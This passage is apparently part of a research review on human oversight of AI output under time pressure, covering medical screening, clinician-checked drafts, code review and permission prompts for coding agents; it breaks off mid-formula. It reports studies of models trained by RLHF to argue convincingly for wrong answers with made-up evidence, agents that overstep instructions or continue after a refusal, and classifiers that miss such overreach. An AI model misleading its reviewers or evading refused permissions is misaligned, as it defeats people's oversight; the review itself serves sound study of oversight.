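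These results are much better than those from the fast cervical screeners, and the difference in design may explain why. The ThinPrep device shortens the search of each slide, whereas in MASAI a radiologist still read every mammogram and the AI mostly replaced the second reader. Nobody asked the radiologists to speed up, so MASAI did not test using the AI to give each radiologist more women per hour. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began its own trial in November 2026, which is to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* warns that AI will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

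MASAI counted readings but did not time them. The best source on reading time is *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study of about 460,000 women in which 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use an AI viewer. The AI tagged examinations as "normal" if it rated them very unlikely to show cancer. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the rest. The AI tagged 59% as normal, so the mean was about 50 seconds. The researchers could not time readings without the AI, so nobody knows how much of the difference is time saved. Radiologists would probably have read many of the easy mammograms quickly anyway.

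The tags also split one queue into two with very different cancer rates. Among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers, or about one in 7,700. Among the rest, they found one in 64. At 39 seconds per examination, reading the normal queue once takes about 84 hours for every cancer found. Readers who know that a mammogram comes from that queue have reason to search it less carefully, and the low-prevalence effect predicts that they will miss some of its cancers. In the other queue, the higher cancer rate may lower readers' threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* suggests.

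Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would happen if nobody read the items marked normal. The mean reading time per woman would fall from 50 seconds to 27. They estimated that detection would still be 16.7% higher than with standard reading, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. The estimate needs to be tested in a trial, because the study was observational and its detection figures leave out cancers that appeared after screening. But it does raise the question of why reviewers should look at "normal" items, if those quick looks take nearly half of their time and find about 1% of the cancers.

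### When the machine is wrong

Part of a reviewer's job after machine screening is to catch the machine's mistakes, and several experiments suggest radiologists are poor at this. Sánchez describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. They saw suggested ratings they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

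| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The size of the drop doesn't show how large it would be in ordinary practice, because a real screening system is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and no patient depended on these ratings. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 experiment with brain scans, found a smaller effect, and none among the most experienced readers. Nine readers saw scans on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both cases.

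False alarms like these direct a careful reader to a particular spot, where they can see that nothing is wrong, but when the AI misses a cancer, the reader has no mark to check. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten readers from the English screening programme looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small, and its test set contained far more AI errors than usual. Still, the result fits the idea of a quitting threshold, because an unmarked image gives the reader a reason to stop searching.

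It may help to show the AI's rating only after the reader has made a judgment. In the German study, radiologists first read each examination without prompts. If they judged one normal that the AI rated as highly suspicious, an alert showed them where to look again. They saw 2,233 alerts, on fewer than 1% of examinations, and accepted about half. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or one for every 11 alerts. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, but they were so rare that they added less than a second to the average reading time. Some of those cancers would have been found anyway, since each woman had two readers.

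### Wrong advice and a ten-second clock

Tight time budgets could make reviewers rely more on the machine, because accepting its answer is the fastest way to finish. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested this with 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. They had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round.

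The AI reduced the mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But some genetic tests need at least 25% tumour cells, so in practice it often matters most whether an estimate reaches that threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, people abandoned their earlier judgment and switched to the AI's side of the threshold. They corrected a mistake 29 times and turned a right answer into a wrong one 38 times. The study's headline automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 estimates. The AI was right for many of those estimates, so the rate among people who received wrong advice must have been higher.

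The countdown did not change how often this happened, with 19 cases under it and 19 without it. The errors in those cases averaged 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases and such a wide spread, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger that people moved further towards the AI's estimate under the countdown. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the estimate and 1 means adopting it, they averaged 0.55 with the countdown and 0.49 without it, a statistically significant difference.

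Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) analysed the same experiment further in *Stuck on Suggestions*. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the person's own first estimate did, and its influence was greater under the countdown. People with more experience, and those who had been more confident when working alone, relied on the AI less.

The rise from 0.49 to 0.55 is small for a cut to ten seconds, though people normally make these estimates quickly anyway. The researchers note that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one. Pathologists with a long queue can spend less time on easy slides and more on hard ones, which the countdown prevented. They can also judge fewer slides to be hard, as the cervical screeners did.

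## How well do people check AI-written text and code under time pressure?

The pathologists who worked against a countdown had to check one number against one image. Text takes longer to check, because the reviewer has to read all of it and compare it with its source material. Many American clinicians now check AI-written text in their inboxes. When a patient writes through an online portal, a language model drafts a reply, which the clinician can edit and send, or ignore.

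*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in live hospital systems. Clinicians in the live pilots typically used no more than 20% of the drafts. In one pilot, they used only 2.6% with little or no editing.

The drafts didn't clearly save time either. A pilot with 162 clinicians found no change in how long they spent reading messages or writing replies, though they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Another pilot, covering 10,679 replies, found that reading took longer and replies grew longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI drafts, likewise found low use, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings.

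Some of the extra work comes from drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used the activity logs of 75 clinicians at a New York health system, where software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that clinicians never answered. NYU researchers said the drafts could save clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. For every 100 messages, 20 would get a reply, so the drafts could save at most 400 seconds. Looking at each of the other 80 drafts for five seconds would take just as long.

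The live pilots counted clicks, edits and minutes but didn't plant errors, so they can't show what share of faulty drafts clinicians sent. The logs also don't show whether a clinician rejected a draft because of its tone or because they spotted a dangerous mistake. Hu and colleagues describe a simulated study, using 100 invented messages to cancer doctors, in which about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

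### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

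Doctors offered flawed suggestions in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the doctors offered flawed advice got only about 62% of the other three right. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors may be larger.

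The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice. But bad advice can also do harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below what people achieved without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a way to direct doctors' attention. In it, 72 doctors worked through six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, and the suggestions for three of the cases again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on the average rating from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light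 can only help with errors that the other models detect, and they may detect planted errors more easily than errors a model makes by itself.

Results from cardiology are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of answers from AMIE, a medical model. The researchers concluded that a supervising cardiologist usually catches such hallucinations, many of which were mild. However, the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed. Researchers who plant errors can also count the ones reviewers miss.

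### Who follows wrong advice when time is short?

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied the time pressure, whereas the trials above gave everyone the same amount of time. In its main experiment, 316 people spent 20 minutes solving logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the conditions had a clock that counted down from 60 seconds for each puzzle. The numbers turned red when it reached zero, but people could carry on.

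Some people saw the AI's advice together with the puzzle. Others had to answer on their own first and could then change their answer. In the table, "faulty advice" includes second-best medicines, which earned half a point.

| | Time per puzzle | Faulty advice followed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first, no clock | 76 s | 41% | 0.77 |
| Advice first, clock | 41 s | 59% | 0.74 |
| Own answer first, no clock | 79 s | 36% | 0.79 |
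| Own answer first, clock | 55 s | 44% | 0.76 |
| No AI, no clock | 86 s | – | 0.66 |
| No AI, clock | 44 s | – | 0.51 |

When the advice came first, time pressure raised the share of faulty advice that people followed from 41% to 59%, a statistically significant increase. It also nearly halved the time per puzzle, while scores fell by only three points out of 100 because people accepted good advice more readily too. Speed and scores alone are therefore poor measures of oversight, because a reviewer's job is to stop faulty advice, and people under time pressure stopped only 41% of it.

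Some participants consistently trusted the AI more than others did. Those who followed the most faulty advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the last ten as well, with or without time pressure. Under time pressure, the less trusting half scored higher than either the AI alone or people without AI, while the more trusting half did no better than the AI alone. An exploratory analysis suggests that the more trusting half benefited from answering before they saw the advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, their accuracy was 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to commit to an answer first.

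Time pressure seems to raise reliance on average when the advice comes first, but it is still unknown whether it does so for everyone or only for trusting people. Each person in the main experiment worked either with time pressure or without it, so it's impossible to tell who would have changed. In an earlier experiment, 159 people did both. When the advice came first, they followed 51% of faulty advice without time pressure and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is also less reliable because people who had worked under time pressure stayed fast after it was removed. Personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who would rely too much on the advice.

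Haste can also make people rely on the AI less. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving people less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on reliance, but giving them less time to revise it usually reduced reliance. People in a hurry may stay with whichever answer they had first, which would explain both sets of results. If so, the order in which reviewers see things matters more the less time they have.

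### Three minutes per answer

Advice on a logic puzzle is simply right or wrong, but a language model can also argue for its answer. Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate outputs and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this teaches models to win approval for wrong answers.

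Researchers compared the outputs of small models from 2023 before and after training, and knew which outputs were correct. They hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with an automatic rater built for the task and once with a general one.

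| | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, rater built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers, general rater | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

For programs, the reviewers' sensitivity therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. The models' accuracy barely improved. The reviewers' effort did not drop either. People judging answers used the full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

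The errors were harder to find after training. Before training, a model's argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the error. After training, its arguments were consistent and included convincing evidence, some of which it had made up. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own. Its faulty programs passed all of these tests, whereas the untrained model's faulty programs usually failed the first one.

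Three minutes was also too short to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,800 words, and would take most people around 15 minutes. Reviewers could search for a relevant paragraph or trust the argument. Wen and colleagues didn't test a group with more time, so their results don't show how many of the errors were due to the limit.

Later work has undermined part of the study. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automatic raters never saw the passage. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance to learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the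 general rater with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the rater's scores rise while accuracy fell.

The researchers found that training had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the tests on people. The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. Its results about the reviewers are more reliable, because people with a few minutes per item approved more of the models' wrong answers, regardless of how the models came to argue more convincingly.

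### Longer code changes and longer queues

Programmers had rules of thumb for review speed long before AI wrote much code. The best known come from a 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco, published by SmartBear, which sells code-review software. SmartBear advised reviewers to look at no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, go no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. These limits are sensible advice, but the study did not measure when reviewers start to miss a larger share of defects, because it counted the defects they reported per line without knowing how many there were to find.

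Even within these limits, a single AI-assisted change can fill a whole review session. LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* draws on 8.1 million pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they take effect) from 4,800 teams. Larridin, which summarises the same data, reports that a quarter of AI-assisted requests exceeded 408 lines, while a quarter of other requests exceeded 157. At 400 lines an hour, a 408-line request takes about an hour to review and a 157-line request takes 24 minutes.

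Changes written by AI agents also wait longer for someone to start reviewing them, at 1,055 minutes (about 18 hours) compared with 201 minutes (about three and a half hours) for unassisted ones. Reviewers may put these changes off because they are long, or because no colleague is waiting for an answer. Lines reports in *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code* that teams accept AI-assisted pull requests less than half as often as human-written ones. Reviewers may be catching many faults, or developers may be abandoning more of the requests.

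Faros AI, another company that analyses engineering data, compared teams as they adopted more AI. Dubach reports its 2025 results, which cover more than 10,000 developers, in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, which were 154% larger, and review time per pull request rose 91%. If these averages can be multiplied, the teams had about five times as many lines to review, and review time per line fell by about a quarter. Much of the recorded time was probably waiting, so reviewers probably spent even less time reading each line.

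The 2026 results, from 22,000 developers, are worse. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, reports that the median review took 5.4 times as long at high AI adoption as at low adoption, and that there were 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request. Hyrax (2026) adds that merges with no review rose by 31.3%. Osmani reports that the defect rate per developer rose from 9% to 54%, but Hyrax reports that bugs per developer rose by 54%. Hyrax's version is more likely to be right, because the 2025 results showed a 9% rise in bugs. The 9% and 54% are therefore probably the increases reported in 2025 and 2026, rather than a sixfold jump in the defect rate.

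Larger changes are a simpler explanation than worse review for much of the 3.4-fold rise in incidents. If the number of faults per line stayed the same, a change 2.5 times as long would contain 2.5 times as many faults. Suppose that incidents are proportional to the faults that get past review. If reviewers went from catching half of all faults to catching none, incidents would only double. For worse review alone to explain a 3.4-fold rise, reviewers would need to have caught at least 71% of faults before, even if they now caught none. Reviewers may well be missing a larger share too, but finding out would require a count of the faults they caught as well as the incident data.

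All of these companies sell software to engineering teams and benefit when people believe review is a bottleneck. Their figures for size and waiting time are more trustworthy than the explanations given for them, because the figures come from automatic records. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ from other teams in ways unrelated to review.

### "AI brain fry"

Reviewers with longer queues might also tire sooner. Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies for *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026). They define brain fry as mental fatigue from using or supervising AI tools when this demands more than a person can cope with, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. Workers described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and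 headaches.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI, at most about 210 people, said they had ever experienced "brain fry". The rate was 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and around 9% among managers. Workers who did a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, according to Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users*. They felt more productive with up to three AI tools and less productive with more than three.

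Allwork.Space's *Heavy AI Use Is Causing Brain Fry Among Workers, Study Finds* (2026) reports that workers with brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones. The error figures come from a survey, so they include only mistakes that workers remembered and were willing to report. The study didn't test how many known faults workers missed. Exhaustion may make people notice or remember more of their mistakes, or a serious mistake may leave them feeling more exhausted. Overwork could also cause both, without AI oversight being responsible.

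Self-reports can also mislead in the other direction. The clinicians with AI-drafted replies felt less burdened, although the logs showed no time saved. Research on radiologists has rarely linked measures of fatigue to missed findings. The brain fry survey is a good reason to take complaints about AI supervision seriously, and it suggests which jobs to study. Employers can't use it to predict how many more faults a tired reviewer will let through, or after how many hours.

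### Why checking can cost as much as doing

Checking work is much quicker than doing it when the reviewer only has to look for surface flaws, as in proofreading a letter. Checking whether a drafted reply to a patient is right takes longer than people often expect, because the clinician must read the patient's message, look up the relevant history and decide what they would advise. This is most of the thinking needed to write the reply, and they still have to read the draft.

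Suppose that writing a reply takes D minutes, checking a draft takes C, and the clinician can use a share u of the drafts without changes and writes the rest from scratch. Then drafts save time only if

$$C < u \times D$$

If clinicians can use 20% of the drafts, checking a draft must take less than a fifth as long as writing a reply for the drafts to save time overall. In the NYU data, a saving of 20 seconds was 7% of the response time, so a reply took a little under five minutes. The clinician would have less than a minute to check each draft. The real limit is tighter because clinicians edit most of the drafts they use.

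In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing such drafts need. They paid clinicians to write careful replies to 300 real messages and compared these with drafts from three fairly small language models. Without special training or guidance, the models' drafts contained only 26% of what the clinician had written, and 7% of the draft matched the clinician's reply. A clinician who wanted their own version would have to delete almost the whole draft and write three-quarters of the reply.

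Those figures overstate the problem, because two good doctors would also write different replies, and a clinician may be happy to send a draft they wouldn't have written. The study measured text, not how long clinicians took. It also found that the models were particularly poor at asking patients for more information. Sarah Preum, one of the researchers, says in Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing Burden* (2026) that AI "can sound like a doctor but not think like one".

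Reviewers can easily miss a question that the draft should have asked, because nothing on the page looks wrong. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, likewise notes that reviewers have to recognise what is absent. In one comparison, the software drafted a note for a 15-minute appointment in about a minute. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. The editing was worthwhile, since human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

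Reviewers in a hurry used to be able to skim the clear parts of a text and slow down at muddled or contradictory ones, which often meant that the writer didn't understand the subject. But a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes people trust AI too much, but found no study that had tested this directly. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports better evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably help, and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers.

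People can check output quickly when a simple test shows whether it is right, which is why programmers run code instead of only reading it. But a test can't reveal a fault it doesn't cover. The students in Wen and colleagues' experiment wrote a handful of tests for each program, while the researchers' own set, written by people with no time limit, averaged 34. The alien puzzles were also only partly easy to check. People could quickly confirm that a recommended medicine was allowed, but to learn whether a better one existed, they had to work through the remaining rules, which meant solving the puzzle themselves.

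## How well do people judge the actions of AI agents when asked to approve them?

Someone who approves an AI agent's action has to predict what the action will do. When a coding agent wants to run a command, its user usually sees a line or two of text and can answer within a second. The command may start a script the user has never read, or send a file without showing its contents. Anthropic says developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

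### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

In Anthropic's August 2026 experiment, testers stopped few dangerous commands at any point in a session, and fewer as it went on. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

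They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught a command, and the rest of this table can be calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

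The testers stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Adding one of these testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Tiredness and habituation explain only part of this poor result. Testers missed about five out of six commands even early in a session, and their catch rate then fell from about 17% to about 5%. If all the testers had done as well as those who saw the command early, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, so the decline during sessions accounts for about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. Habituation could explain more if testers were already used to approving such prompts before the study began.

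The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been people who approved everything quickly from the start.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. Developers have a strong reason to stop a command that would delete their own files, and they know whether they asked for it. Testers might reasonably assume that a test environment contains nothing worth protecting. It is also unclear how much these testers knew about such commands. Anthropic's text calls them professional testers, but a chart caption that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers".

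Anthropic published these results while it was making the classifier its default. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic's classifier was probably far more selective, because an earlier version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff, according to the company's account of how it built the system. But that version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. A user working on their own project should be better at judging what they have agreed to. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step back for people who check every action carefully.

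None of these problems is likely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%, but they make 14% a poor estimate of how often developers would stop a dangerous command on their own machines.

### Experiments that also counted false alarms

Two smaller experiments measured both how often people stop bad actions and how often they refuse harmless ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied actions that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent copies the raw invoice data into a report, then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

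Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four displays, with 20 people assigned to each. Both d′ (how well people told unsafe requests from harmless ones) and c (how much evidence they needed before refusing) can be calculated from the published rates.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
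|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 1.6 | 0.3 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the overall effect spelled out | 75.8% | 85.8% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 33.2 s |

With more evidence, people became better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones and also more inclined to refuse. They took about twice as long and rated the work as much more demanding. Spelling out an action's effect, rather than showing the same facts in a log, cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this could be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either display.

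Even with the shortest description, these volunteers stopped 45% of unsafe requests, more than three times the share that Anthropic's testers stopped. The volunteers did better although two-thirds of their unsafe requests could be recognised only from earlier steps, while Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous. A likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, whereas the testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session. The volunteers also had nothing to do except review. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that professionals who rarely see a violation may behave differently.

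Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks they had given it and seven went beyond those tasks. A group of 34 had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and 40.3% of those that went beyond the tasks, and spent about eight seconds on each action.

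Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of the 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers might welcome. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. If the airport call is excluded, the approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32%.

Another group of 35 people set rules in advance for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They could tell the agent to go ahead, to ask first or never to do it. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then faced an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. Seeing fewer prompts didn't seem to make them more careful. They approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were shown, and their approval rate for each of the seven actions was higher than that of the people who saw 18 prompts. Perhaps setting the rules made people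 feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test why. Yan also added some people to this group without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

### Why approval rates don't measure accuracy

An approval rate doesn't measure how well people judge an agent's actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. That may be true, but careful users could have the same approval rate. Suppose two users each see 1,000 prompts, ten of them dangerous, and each approves 970. One refuses all ten dangerous prompts and 20 harmless ones. The other refuses 30 at random and will most likely catch none of the dangerous ones.

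Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts a task, compared with 3% of individual actions. This suggests that they read plans more closely, but they can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which they seldom do with a routine command. The higher rejection rate therefore doesn't show that users would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

A high approval rate may not mean that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit. Someone with that experience may conclude that refusing is pointless.

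Hospitals have the same problem with warnings that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug. The doctor can accept or override the warning, and many hospitals track the override rate. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) looked at 157,483 warnings and checked whether a sample of the overrides had been right. Doctors overrode 77% of allergy warnings and 78% of warnings about patients' kidney function. The researchers judged 92% of the sampled allergy overrides appropriate but only 12% of the kidney ones, so the override rate alone did not show how good the doctors' judgment was.

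The same caution applies to automatic checks. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. These figures measure how much the tool disturbs its users, not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

### Users who turn the prompts off

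Many users have arranged to see fewer approval prompts or none. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules cover one harmless command, but Anthropic says 5% of users allow any command and another 43% allow programs such as Python, which can do almost anything. It's unclear whether these percentages are of all users or only those with a rule. 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

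These settings also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret. Users write rules for commands they would have approved anyway, so a larger share of the remaining prompts should be for doubtful commands. A broad rule can also cover a dangerous command, which nobody then reviews.

Public complaints suggest that this second problem is common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. At least six reports involved both. So in most of the 105 cases nobody looked at the action, and better judgment at the prompt couldn't have helped.

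The reports can't show how often such damage happens, because most sessions that go well never produce a report, and neither does damage that nobody notices. People may also be more willing to blame a product in public than to admit that they approved a bad command. The 31 cases still show that users can lack the information they need to judge a request. If a prompt asks to run a setup script by name, for example, the user can't judge the request without opening the script. Zhong and colleagues found that the agents were often no better informed. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

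Experienced users are more likely to let the agent work without approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. New users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in around 9%, where a turn is the work an agent does between starting and stopping.

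Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That's plausible, but some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if experienced users watched no more closely, because users who approve everything in advance can't stop the agent by refusing an action and have to interrupt it instead. The reasons for interrupting aren't strong evidence of concern about safety either. In 32% of cases users wanted to add missing technical information or correct something, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

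Interrupting an agent also works only if the user can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would take about four that can't be undone. Complex tasks also get less supervision, with some form of human involvement visible for 67% of actions, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

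Anthropic compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. If prompts protected users well, the manually approved sessions should have had less harm. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged three times as large a share of classifier sessions as of manual ones, the classifier sessions would have the higher overall rate of harm.

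### When more review lets more danger through

Concern about asking people to approve every action an AI agent takes is now widespread. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, write that this kind of oversight "is already showing strain". They propose that people decide at set points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is.

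Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how extra review could backfire. An automatic guard gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions below a cut-off run at once, and the rest go to a simulated reviewer, who gets worse as the work piles up. The reviewer's reliability r, the chance of catching a dangerous action, is

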